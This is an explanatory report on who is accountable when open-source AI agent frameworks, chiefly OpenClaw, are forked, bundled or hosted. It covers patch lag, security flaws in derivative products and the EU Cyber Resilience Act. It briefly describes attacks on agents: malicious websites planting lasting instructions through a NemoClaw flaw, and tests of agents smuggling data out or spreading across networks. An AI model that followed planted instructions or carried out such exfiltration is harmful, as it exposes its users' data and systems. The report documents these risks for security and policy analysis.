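# Who is accountable when open-source agent frameworks are forked and redeployed

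## What happens when an agent framework is forked and redeployed?

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools such as files, browsers, messaging apps and the command line, so that it can carry out tasks on a computer as well as write text. Many frameworks are open source, meaning their developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone copy it, change it, rename it, sell it or run it for others. Large companies and hobbyists do all of these, often within weeks of a release. When a copy deletes someone's files or leaks their email, most of its code may have come from developers who have never heard of the company selling it. Those who might be held responsible include the original developers, any foundation that supports them, whoever made the copy, the company that sells it, the firm that hosts it and the person who runs it. European and American law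 treat these parties differently, and the treatment depends largely on what each of them did with the code.

### What a framework does

The best-known example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent as a program that runs on the user's machine, connects to messaging apps, email and calendars, and does chores such as answering certain emails or making reservations. Another example is goose, a framework from the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up, took it in.

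*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) traces how OpenClaw handles a request. Suppose a user asks the agent over WhatsApp to move an appointment. The framework receives the message, checks whether the sender may give instructions, and matches the message to an earlier conversation. It then sends the request and the relevant context to a language model. The model replies with text, which may be an answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the framework opens the browser or runs the command, passes the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. It saves the conversation and the logs on the user's disk.

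Each tool an agent uses needs a permission. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), from a Chinese security company, lists reading and writing files, running commands, controlling a browser, compiling code, and inbound and outbound network access. An agent with all these permissions can do most of what its user can do. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent, can narrow the access, and the default settings already narrow some of it. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat channels a stranger who messages the agent gets only a pairing code. Container images, which are ready-made packages for servers, accept outside connections by default, so their operators have to add authentication themselves. The developers write in OpenClaw's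 documentation that no "perfectly secure" setup exists, and they advise starting with the smallest access that works. Anyone who repackages the framework can change these defaults.

The language model is separate from the framework and usually comes from a different supplier. It produces text, and the framework determines how that text is used. Wang and colleagues ran 205 security tests on OpenClaw and five related products, in some cases comparing products that used the same model. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 8.33% of the tests that involved spreading between machines on a network, while KimiClaw, a hosted product that uses OpenClaw and the same model, carried out 66.67%. Those percentages fit one and eight successes in twelve tests, so the exact gap means little, and the hosted setup may differ in more than its code. The model also affected the results. On OpenClaw, attempts to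 smuggle data out succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini. The model maker is therefore not necessarily responsible for everything an agent does wrong.

### OpenClaw's history

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw over a weekend in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to the blogger seongokryu in *From OpenClaw to NemoClaw*, Clawdbot became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after the AI company Anthropic complained that "Clawd" infringed its trademark, and Moltbot became OpenClaw on January 30. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support. OpenAI hired Steinberger but did not acquire the project, although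 some accounts, including seongokryu's, say it did.

The foundation followed in July 2026. OpenClaw's announcement describes it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, set up to keep the project independent and under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notice on copies. The announcement lists ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Red Hat and Tencent supply maintainers, the people who control what goes into the code and its releases. Tencent's security team also has a direct channel to the project for sharing vulnerabilities. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI. Funding, employment and control are therefore divided among different people and organisations, which makes it harder to determine whether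 the foundation is an "open-source software steward", a category in EU law with its own duties.

OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks from users of GitHub, which hosts the code) and 81,000 forks by August 26, 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The code changes fast. *After the Party* (2026) reports 2,151 commits, or recorded changes, in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June, so a copy made in April and not updated was far behind by the summer.

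### Five ways of reusing the code

Developers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who copies or builds on it "downstream". Downstream reuse takes at least five forms, which differ in who must act before a security fix reaches the user.

Strictly speaking, a fork is a copy of the code that someone else develops separately, as Neovim is of the text editor Vim. The agent framework ZeroClaw has a fork under the account name openagen. ZeroClaw's developers complain in their README file, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that this fork impersonates their project. Forks can also help users of abandoned software. When the maintainers of tokio-tar, a widely used component for unpacking archive files, stopped looking after it, a fork from the company Astral supplied the security fix that tokio-tar's users needed.

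Some products bundle a copy of the framework, so their users may never visit the original project. The developers of ClickClaw, a small desktop app, advertise that the download includes the OpenClaw runtime. Help Net Security's *Tencent’s QClaw AI agent app arrives on Windows and macOS* reports that QClaw, a larger example, builds on OpenClaw and that its international test began with up to 20,000 users in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) introduced an experimental release of Scout, an assistant for Teams, Outlook and other office software "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology." Scout combines OpenClaw code with Microsoft's identity and security controls. Microsoft takes in every package through its own signed supply chain, so it controls which version of the code Scout customers run.

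An installer or wrapper sets up the upstream framework and adds something around it. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes a package that installs OpenClaw's assistants with one command and adds OpenShell, a runtime that restricts what the agent can reach. NVIDIA offers both as an early preview. Wrapping can be hard to distinguish from bundling. ClickClaw's developers say that their app "wraps" the installation, but the app includes its own copy of OpenClaw, and that matters more for deciding who is responsible than the term the developers use.

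With a hosted version, the software runs on the supplier's servers and the user only connects to it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offers this to subscribers on its higher-priced plans through Kimi's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud*. Moonshot sets up the agent and selects the model. The same service can connect to an OpenClaw installation on the user's own computer, as Wang and colleagues note, so one brand name can cover two quite different arrangements.

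A rewrite copies a framework's design but not its code. ZeroClaw, a single program written in Rust, does much the same job as OpenClaw, which is written in TypeScript. ZeroClaw calls outside models, acts through a command line, a browser and other tools, and can import a user's OpenClaw memory and configuration. seongokryu describes similar programs in other languages, including NullClaw in Zig and PicoClaw in Go. A rewrite may still have the original's security flaws.

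| Form of reuse | Example | Who must act before an upstream fix reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | openagen's copy of ZeroClaw | The fork's maintainer, then the user |
| Bundled copy | ClickClaw, QClaw, Microsoft Scout | The product's developer, then often the user |
| Installer or wrapper | NemoClaw | The installer's developer if it fixes a version; otherwise the user |
| Hosted version | Kimi Claw | The host |
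| Rewrite | ZeroClaw | The rewrite's developers, who must check their own code for the same flaw |

A "derivative product" is anything that contains, wraps or builds on upstream code, which includes every row except the last. A "redeployer" is any person or organization that supplies such code to others as its own product or service.

### Why 81,000 forks are not 81,000 products

GitHub's *About forks* defines a fork as a copy of a repository that stays connected to the original. Forks on GitHub are mostly used to suggest changes, and an outsider normally has to make one first, so correcting a single spelling mistake in OpenClaw can add one to its fork count. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call forks made for this purpose "social forks" and reserve "hard fork" for independent development.

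Hard forks are rare. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, started from 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and examined 2.9 million forks. They kept a fork only if it had changed in the previous twelve months, had at least ten stars, and contained at least 100 commits of its own. 3,820 passed, or about one in 760. (The paper prints the share as 0.08%, but its counts give 0.13%.) At that rate, OpenClaw's 81,000 forks would include a little over 100 that somebody actively develops. This estimate is rough because active forks cluster around a few projects and the data come from a 2025 snapshot, before OpenClaw took off. Many of the rest may be unchanged copies. Mockus (2026), in *Deforking the World of Code*, searched a global archive of source code for 135 million forks listed in GitHub's records. About 65% were missing, which Mockus attributes to copies that nobody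 ever added anything to.

The count also misses products. A company that changes the name and logo and then sells the result would fail the 100-commit test. A copy inside a desktop installer need not appear on GitHub as a fork, and ClickClaw has its page on a different code-hosting site. Some firms also keep private versions. Steinberger complained to GitHub that companies do not contribute back by default, and that some just maintain a fork and don't care. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many derivative products exist, and the upstream project has no way to get one because the licence does not require copiers to announce themselves.

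### Three kinds of accountability

People who ask who is "accountable" for a copy may have any of three things in mind.

A duty to keep software secure applies before anything goes wrong. It requires someone to look for flaws, fix them and tell users, and a public authority can enforce it even if nobody has lost anything. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates such duties for hardware and software sold in the EU.

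Liability to pay for harm begins with a loss. The person who suffered it brings a claim, and a court asks what caused the loss and whether the law requires the defendant to compensate the victim.

The state punishes breaches of public rules with fines, bans on sale or, for crimes, prison. It can do so even if there is no victim, and if there is one, they may receive nothing. Export controls and sanctions are public rules of this kind. A developer can break them even if the code has no defect, because the problem may be who received it.

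These questions overlap. An authority can fine a manufacturer for neglecting its security duties, and a court may treat the same neglect as evidence in a claim for compensation. But a company that meets its security duties can still have to compensate someone, because EU product liability law does not require the victim to prove fault. So even if a maintainer is not liable for compensation, the other two questions may remain open.

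### An invented chain

Suppose a volunteer maintainer publishes an agent framework under the MIT licence, and a foundation supports the project. A forker copies the code, renames it and develops it separately. A company builds a desktop product on the fork and sells it under its own brand. A hosting firm runs the same fork on its servers and charges for access. One of the company's customers installs the desktop product, gives it access to a folder of files, and loses the files.

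The cause is a flaw in the original framework. The maintainer publishes a fix on day 0, and the forker adopts it on day 20. The customer, whose copy still contains the flaw, loses the data on day 45. The company ships the fix on day 60.

Patch lag is the time between a fix upstream and its arrival in a downstream copy. Here it is 20 days for the fork and 60 for the desktop product, because the company took another 40 days to ship the fix after the forker adopted it. Both delays contributed to the loss. If the company had shipped the fix as soon as the fork had it, the customer would have been safe from day 20. If the forker had adopted the fix at once and the company had still taken 40 days, the update would have gone out on day 40, five days before the loss. The company could also have watched the upstream project, where the fix had been public for 45 days when the files disappeared. The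 hosting firm's subscribers lost nothing, but they ran the same flawed code until the firm updated its servers.

This example leaves some facts open because the legal outcome may depend on them: which countries the parties are in, whether the customer is a private person or a business, whether the forker earns anything from the fork, and whether the company knew about the fix before day 45.

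## Do security flaws travel with the copied code?

Some do. A product that contains an old copy of OpenClaw has that version's flaws until somebody replaces the copy. But a product can also have flaws that OpenClaw never had, and a rewrite that shares no code with OpenClaw can still have the same flaws. Different people can repair each kind of flaw, so it matters which kind caused the harm.

### The 360 study

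The main evidence on OpenClaw and its relatives comes from the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, which published its results on May 19, 2026. It confirmed 23 flaws across OpenClaw and ten other products, with at least one in each. The other ten include rewrites, such as ZeroClaw and PicoClaw, and products that contain OpenClaw code.

The institute searched for security flaws with an AI system it calls a vulnerability-mining agent. The agent looks for places where outsiders can reach a product, follows data through the code, and compares the product's components with records of known flaws. 360 reported all 23 flaws to the developers and to Chinese vulnerability databases.

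| Product | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| OpenClaw | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CoPaw | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| PicoClaw | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LobsterAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AutoClaw, Molili, ZeroClaw | 0 | 1 each | 0 | 3 |
| ClawX, QClaw, Winclaw | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 3 |
| All | 2 | 10 | 11 | 23 |

Eight of the flaws involve authentication or access control, meaning the software let someone act without properly checking who they were or what they were allowed to do. Four, including both critical flaws in CoPaw, let an attacker run commands remotely. Another six leak information or expose files that should be off limits.

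360 has a commercial interest in the study, which it uses to promote its agent, but at least some of the findings have outside support. In April 2026, Huanqiu's *360漏洞挖掘智能体最新发现OpenClaw三大漏洞,以AI监管AI守护智能体安全*, a Chinese news report that also sounds promotional, said that OpenClaw had fixed and disclosed three flaws found by the same agent. They are the same types of flaw as three of the four OpenClaw entries in 360's table. If they are the same flaws, the severity ratings are unreliable, because Huanqiu rates a script approval flaw as high and a denial-of-service flaw as medium, while 360's table reverses them.

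360 also does not explain how it chose the ten products, how much effort the agent spent on each, or how many of the agent's suspicions were false. Nanobot's seven flaws may mean that its code is worse, or only that the agent had more of it to read. The case studies identify products only by labels such as "Claw1", and 360 does not count how many of the 23 flaws came from copied code. The study is good evidence that each of the routes below exists, but it doesn't show which is the most common.

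### Inherited, added and repeated flaws

A product that copies OpenClaw's code also copies its security flaws. If a developer ships a version of OpenClaw in an installation package and the upstream maintainers later fix a flaw in that version, users keep the flawed copy until the developer builds a new package and they install it. In the meantime, the flaw is public knowledge. 360 found that the latest version of Claw1, a business product, contained an OpenClaw component with a known authentication bypass because the developers had not moved to the patched version when they packaged it. 360 also surveyed five typical derivative products and found that they commonly build their own features around an OpenClaw core, so other products could easily have the same problem.

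Those extra features introduce the added flaws. A company gives the agent a new ability to make its product stand out, and the new code gives attackers a way in that the original did not have. Updating OpenClaw does not fix these flaws because they are in the company's own code. The product that 360 labels Claw2 added a browser-control feature that did not check who was connecting to it. Claw3 had an email feature that did not check the names of attachments and a search feature that accepted requests from any website.

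Even a product meant to make OpenClaw safer, such as NVIDIA's NemoClaw, can add a flaw. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a mistake in NemoClaw's own network configuration that exposed Ollama, a program for running language models on a local machine, to malicious websites. Those websites could then plant lasting instructions in the agent.

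The same flaw can appear in programs that share no code. Developers who rewrite a framework from scratch still have to make it fetch web pages, accept files from chat apps and run commands, and they can repeat mistakes that OpenClaw's developers had already found. Claw4, an independent rewrite in 360's study, had a filter to stop the agent from contacting internal network addresses, but the filter missed some unusual address formats. OpenClaw had published several advisories about the same gap. Claw5 let files from a chat app be saved outside the agent's working folder, a flaw similar to OpenClaw's earlier mishandling of media file names.

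Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger sample in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, which has its own OpenClaw product, but their data cover AI software in general. They collected 251 disclosed flaws from 18 projects, of which 232 had enough detail to compare. Flaws that let an attacker choose which address a server contacts appeared 11 times across seven projects, and unsafe loading of model files appeared nine times across five. The researchers also built a tool that starts from a known flaw and looks for the same mistake in separately written code. Given eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real.

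The same researchers looked at 53 agent projects that appeared on GitHub in February 2026, soon after OpenClaw became famous, and judged 36 of them to be OpenClaw-like. Those 36 perform the same tasks as OpenClaw and probably face the same security pitfalls.

360 accepts that rewriting the code still prevents flaws from being inherited directly. Some rewriters also add protections because they have read about OpenClaw's problems, but these can fail too. Claw6 limited how often someone could guess its pairing code, but an attacker could evade the limit. Claw7 scanned add-ons for malicious code before running them, but the scanner did not cover a second way of uploading files.

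### What hundreds of advisories mean

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and usually points to a fix. OpenClaw had more than 535 advisories by May 11, 2026, according to 360. OpenClaw's blog gives 535 for April 30, so the true figure for May 11 was probably higher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, downloaded 602 advisories covering January 31 to May 15, or nearly six a day.

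Someone in each downstream team has to read the security advisories and work out whether the team's copy contains the flawed code, whether its customers use the affected feature, and whether the fix will work with the team's own changes. The Nixpkgs security tracker, which serves the people who package software for the Linux distribution NixOS, lists 497 entries for OpenClaw. One describes an authorization flaw in every version from 2026.1.20 until the fix in 2026.5.27. Another describes a flaw that first appeared in 2026.6.1 and disappeared in 2026.6.9, so a copy made in April would never have had it. Many entries apply only if the operator has turned on a particular feature. A team can't assume that every advisory affects its product, or that new advisories don't apply to an old copy.

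Of the 446 advisories for which Zhang and colleagues could recover the flawed code, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. A small team could reasonably start with the third that are high or critical, but would still have 146 to check.

The count doesn't by itself show that OpenClaw is unusually insecure, because it may also reflect how closely people examine the project. 360 attributes the count to features growing faster than protections. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that the project attracts more scrutiny than any other agent, much of it poor. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30 and closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labeled critical. Steinberger has an interest in his explanation, and the project's own maintainers decide which reports are valid. But the two explanations are compatible, since hundreds of reports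 survived the maintainers' review and the project would have received fewer with less scrutiny.

The advisories also overlap. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 of them by component. Of these, 119 were in the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging platforms, where 15 separate connectors each made their own security checks. The software repeatedly identified senders by details that the senders could change. Counting each occurrence separately exaggerates the number of distinct errors. The repetition also suggests that the design makes this mistake likely, and that a developer who copies the design should check for it first.

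The rate of discovery may have fallen since then. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. But one team's audit is hard to compare with months of reports from many sources. Comparing OpenClaw with a derivative product that has published no advisories is even harder, because the product may be secure, nobody may have looked for flaws, or its developers may fix them without announcing it.

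Redeployers have another reason to be careful with the security reports that OpenClaw rejected. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that the software is for "one trusted person per agent". Anyone who shares the agent shares its access to tools, and the maintainers consider this intended. A company that sells the same code as a shared office assistant no longer meets the one-person condition, so a report that the maintainers were right to close could describe a real flaw in the company's product.

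### Why fixes arrive late

Patch lag begins before the fix is published. Upstream maintainers already know about the flaw, but 360 found that developers of derivative products often have no way to hear about it early. These developers also struggle to fix OpenClaw themselves, particularly when they have bundled it in compiled form, so they wait for the upstream fix. Then they have to repackage, test and distribute their product. If they have changed OpenClaw heavily, the new version may not work with their changes, and they may put off upgrading for longer.

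The usual warning tools can miss a fork. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the example of OSV, a public database that developers use to check code for known flaws. OSV uses the original repository's history to determine which versions are vulnerable. That history doesn't include versions that exist only in a fork, so a search for one of them can return no warning even though the flaw is there. Only major, well-known forks tend to have their own records.

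*Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, a 2024 paper, measures how long security patches took to reach an older project, Neovim, which was forked from Vim. Neovim's developers had ported 134 security patches, with a median delay of 37 days, and more than a quarter took over three months. These figures exclude the patches Neovim had not adopted, a little under a quarter of Vim's security fixes, though some of those may not have been relevant to Neovim.

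Many cryptocurrencies are forks of Bitcoin with minor changes. In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022) found that some of these forks adopted fixes for critical flaws tens of months after disclosure. A fork can also pick up a new flaw from upstream long after the split. According to *BlockScope* (2022), Dogecoin's developers copied a faulty change from Bitcoin without the security check it needed.

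In the broadest attempt to find missing fixes, Lefeuvre and colleagues traced code with known flaws from 7,162 repositories into 2.2 million forks. In 1.7 million of these forks, the latest version appeared to lack at least one fix. Most were probably abandoned or personal copies, so the researchers narrowed the list to serious flaws in popular, recently active forks. They checked 195 combinations of a fork and a flaw by hand and confirmed that the fix was missing in 135 (69%). One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 combinations, and the share fell to 60% when the researchers removed the two most extreme forks. They did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

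They also told the maintainers and received thirteen replies, nine confirming the flaw and four disputing it. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who replied accepted that they had a problem but lacked the people to deal with it.

No comparable measurements seem to exist for OpenClaw's derivatives. The delays could well be longer, since OpenClaw changes much faster than Vim, or shorter, since AI tools can now do much of the work of adapting a patch.

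### Code editors forked from VS Code

Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors that began as forks of Microsoft's VS Code, are a closer commercial comparison. VS Code runs on Electron, a framework that contains Chromium, the browser engine behind Google Chrome. A fix to Chromium therefore has to pass through Electron and VS Code before it reaches the forks.

OX Security, which sells security tools, reported in *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* (2025) that both editors used VS Code 1.99.3 when the current version was 1.103.2. Their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind and had at least 80 known flaws, while Microsoft had kept the Chromium in VS Code up to date. OX Security cautioned that a browser flaw may not affect a desktop application, so attackers could not necessarily use all 80 against the editors.

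OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reports at least 94 known flaws and describes a test of one that Chromium's developers had already fixed. The attack worked on the latest Cursor and Windsurf but failed on the current VS Code. This is better evidence than the version numbers because it shows that VS Code users had protection that users of the forks did not. The test only crashed the editor. OX Security argues that an attacker could develop the same flaw into a way of running code, but it did not demonstrate that.

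When OX Security contacted the two companies in October 2025, Cursor replied that it considered a user crashing their own editor out of scope. Windsurf had not replied by the time OX published. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) found soon afterwards that Windsurf's October release notes listed a newer browser base, while those for Cursor 2.0 mentioned no upgrade. These findings show that a company with a large user base can let a component fall months behind, but they cover 2025 versions and don't establish that either editor is out of date now.

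Moving a product to a new environment can also create security problems. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes editors that recommended extensions under trusted names that an attacker could claim in Open VSX, a public registry. The security company Koi published a harmless placeholder under one of these names, and users installed it more than 500 times. Cursor, Windsurf and Google changed their products. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, added safeguards to the registry, which also help other editors that use it.

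### What shortens the delay

The most direct remedy is early warning, which Tencent's security team can get through its channel to OpenClaw. Tencent also reports flaws to OpenClaw. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* lists 69 flaws the lab has disclosed in 23 products, including several in OpenClaw. One was in OpenClaw's connection to QQ, Tencent's messaging service. Once upstream fixes such a flaw, every other downstream team can take the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to do this kind of upstream reporting.

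OpenClaw has not published figures on how much time the channel saves. The channel also serves one large company with staff to spare for the project. Giving the same warning to thousands of hobbyists would be difficult, because each extra recipient makes it more likely that details leak before the fix is ready. Small forks will probably keep learning about flaws when everyone else does.

Upstream maintainers can make their fixes easier to adopt. According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw's maintainers put the repairs from the Trail of Bits audit into both the newest release and a long-term-support version. Long-term-support versions normally receive security fixes but few new features, so updates are less likely to break a derivative's own changes. The maintainers have also moved functions out of the core and into plugins. A company that keeps its additions in plugins should find it easier to replace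 the core than one that has edited the core throughout.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. It lets a company or its customers check the product for known flaws, and it could have revealed the outdated OpenClaw component in Claw1. But it doesn't reveal a mistake in the company's own browser feature, or one that a rewriter has made again from scratch. The check also finds nothing if the list names a renamed fork that no database covers. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that some speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague called the Act's checks on these lists already obsolete because of the heavy use of generative AI.

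Lefeuvre and colleagues' method traces shared code history across the whole public archive, even when copies have different names, so a fork's maintainers could receive an alert about a flaw reported elsewhere. About three in ten of the alerts they checked by hand were false, and the method cannot cover private copies.

### Who could have fixed each flaw

Upstream maintainers can write a fix for an inherited flaw, but they cannot put it into somebody else's product. In the hypothetical chain, the MIT licence allowed the forker, the company and the hosting firm to take the maintainer's fix directly from upstream. The customer could only wait for the company's update.

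If the flaw had been in a feature the company added, only the company could have fixed it. The maintainer and the forker might never have seen the code. If the product had been a rewrite, its developers would have had to write their own fix, and upstream could have given them at most an advisory describing the mistake.

Operators can rarely repair a bundled component, and OX Security told users of the two editors that they could do nothing about the old browser engine. But operators can withhold an agent's permissions, keep it off the public internet or turn it off. Many still leave their agents exposed to the internet. In March 2026, 360 estimated that a single flaw put more than 170,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw installations at risk, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026).

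Maintainers who are able to change the code may also lack the time and skill to do it. Most of the fork maintainers who answered Lefeuvre and colleagues had full control of their code but could not keep up. If a volunteer and a company with paying customers see the same fix on the same day and both leave it out, it is much easier to blame the company.

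## Why does EU law treat open-source developers differently from manufacturers?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) gives its main security duties to manufacturers, meaning those who make a product, or have it made, and market it under their own name. A volunteer who publishes code and earns nothing from it usually has none of these duties, even if hundreds of products contain the code. That was far from certain when the European Commission proposed the law on September 15, 2022. The CRA covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and developers, companies and legislators argued for over a year about what that phrase should mean for software that anyone can download for free.

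### The Commission's exemption

In recital 10 of its proposal, the Commission exempted open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the binding articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 10, which the European Parliament (2023) reprinted in its report on the proposal, also listed signs of commercial activity. These included charging for the software or for technical support, making money from other services through a software platform, and using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

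Paid support caused the most trouble under the Commission's wording. NLnet Labs, a non-profit, gives its software away but sells support for it, which might have made it a manufacturer. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), projects covered by the draft would have had to put the CE mark on their releases, which is how a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. Critical software such as operating systems would also have needed outside audits. The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, writes that the draft would have covered most of them. That is hard to reconcile with the exemption unless regulators had read "commercial activity" very broadly, which the wording allowed.

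The drafters do not seem to have wanted this result. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*, they told an audience at FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference, in 2023 that they had tried to affect open-source development as little as possible.

### The campaign against the wording

GitHub's position paper *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (January 23, 2023) proposed replacing "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product". Selling software updates or using a free program to sell other services would still have counted, but selling support or consulting, or receiving sponsorship, would not. GitHub also wanted the open-source exemption to appear in the Act's binding articles. It asked legislators to exclude from the Act components that are not finished products, and platforms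 that host code or distribute packages. GitHub had an interest in the last request because it runs both kinds of platform.

GitHub mainly argued that open-source developers may repair a flaw quickly, but the companies that ship their code have often been slow to apply the repair. It cited the credit agency Equifax, which failed to install an available patch in 2017 and leaked the data of nearly 150 million people. The delays in the two VS Code forks, Cursor and Windsurf, fit the same pattern.

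Others worried about the rule's effect on small projects. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs warned that it would create a barrier for volunteers who begin to earn some income. The Internet Systems Consortium's *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) argued that the narrow exemption would discourage projects from employing professionals and push them away from the non-profit model. The argument is a good one, though both organisations were defending their own way of working. Many maintainers who leave flaws unfixed lack people, and a project that takes on heavy legal duties with its first paid contract may decide to stay unpaid.

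On April 17, 2023, a dozen organisations, including the Linux Foundation's European branch and the Open Source Initiative, signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They wrote that open source makes up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, and that the EU was about to regulate it without consulting them in depth. They predicted a "chilling effect" on development. They made four requests, mostly for consultation and recognition, but did not suggest a better definition of commercial activity.

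The complaint about consultation was partly fair. Nicola Danti, the MEP in charge of the file, voluntarily published a list of everyone who had given him input before the committee vote in July. It includes Apple, Huawei and Siemens, as well as GitHub, the Free Software Foundation Europe and OpenForum Europe, but not the Eclipse Foundation, the Linux Foundation or the Open Source Initiative. The campaigners had also started late. Aertsen (2024) admits in *What I learned in Brussels* that they noticed the proposal only after the Commission had published it.

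### Parliament and Council disagree

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Both adopted their negotiating positions on July 19, 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council ready to start interinstitutional negotiations*. Parliament's industry committee approved its text by 61 votes to one, with ten abstentions.

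Under Parliament's text, whether a project was commercial depended on how people developed the software as well as how they supplied it. A project that no single company controlled was probably non-commercial. But if the main contributors were company employees, and they or their employer could decide which changes went into the code, the project was generally commercial. Recurring donations from companies could also indicate that a project was commercial.

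Lawmakers had a reason to look at who controls a project. A company can direct a project through its staff, give the code away and earn money from related business, and it would be odd if publishing the code removed all its duties. But many non-profit projects also depend on regular corporate money and paid contributors. The Free Software Foundation Europe objected in *Cyber Resilience Act & Free Software* (2023) that some of these projects might have to stop because they could not afford to comply. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, wrote in its *Update on EU Software Regulation* that most of the requirements in the summer 2023 text seemed more likely to reduce security than to improve it.

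The governments took the opposite view in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Whether an activity was commercial would depend only on the supply of the software, not on how people had developed it or who had paid for the work. Parliament's consumer protection committee had recommended the same rule in June, in an identical sentence, but the industry committee had not adopted it.

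| Issue | Parliament, July 2023 | Council, July 2023 | Deal, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Recurring donations from companies could make a project commercial | Funding of development is irrelevant | Donations above costs can count, but not if the recipient has no intention of making a profit |
| Contributors employed by companies | Generally commercial if they are the main contributors and they or their employer control the code | Irrelevant | Not enough to make a project commercial |
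| Components | The final product's manufacturer must check them and handle their flaws | The same | A component is on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it |
| Hosting platforms | Hosting alone does not count, so most platforms are not distributors | Distributors only if they supply the software commercially | Hosting alone does not count; platforms are distributors only if they supply commercially |

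OpenClaw did not exist in 2023, but it shows why the choice between Parliament's and the Council's texts mattered. Steinberger makes its technical decisions while working for OpenAI, a major donor, and other companies supply maintainers. A regulator could have used these facts to argue under Parliament's text that OpenClaw was a commercial project, although the foundation's own engineers would have complicated the argument. The developers' employers and the project's donors would not have affected its status under the Council's text.

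### The deal of November 30, 2023

The negotiators kept the phrase "commercial activity" but changed what it means for open source. In the agreed text, released by the Council of the European Union (2023), supplying open-source software is not commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise it. This is close to what GitHub had asked for in January. The negotiators also kept, almost unchanged, the Council's rule that companies can give a project money or code without making it commercial.

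Some legislators wanted a narrower definition of commercial activity than the negotiators agreed to. *48 Amendments of Bart GROOTHUIS related to 2022/0272(COD)* proposed that an activity should be commercial only if somebody charges for the use of a product to make a profit. Under that wording, a company could have given away a desktop agent and made money from users' data or a connected service without having any duties under the CRA. The agreed text still treats both sources of income as possible signs of commercial activity.

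The deal also created the "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. The Eclipse Foundation said this was the first time such a role had appeared in any regulation.

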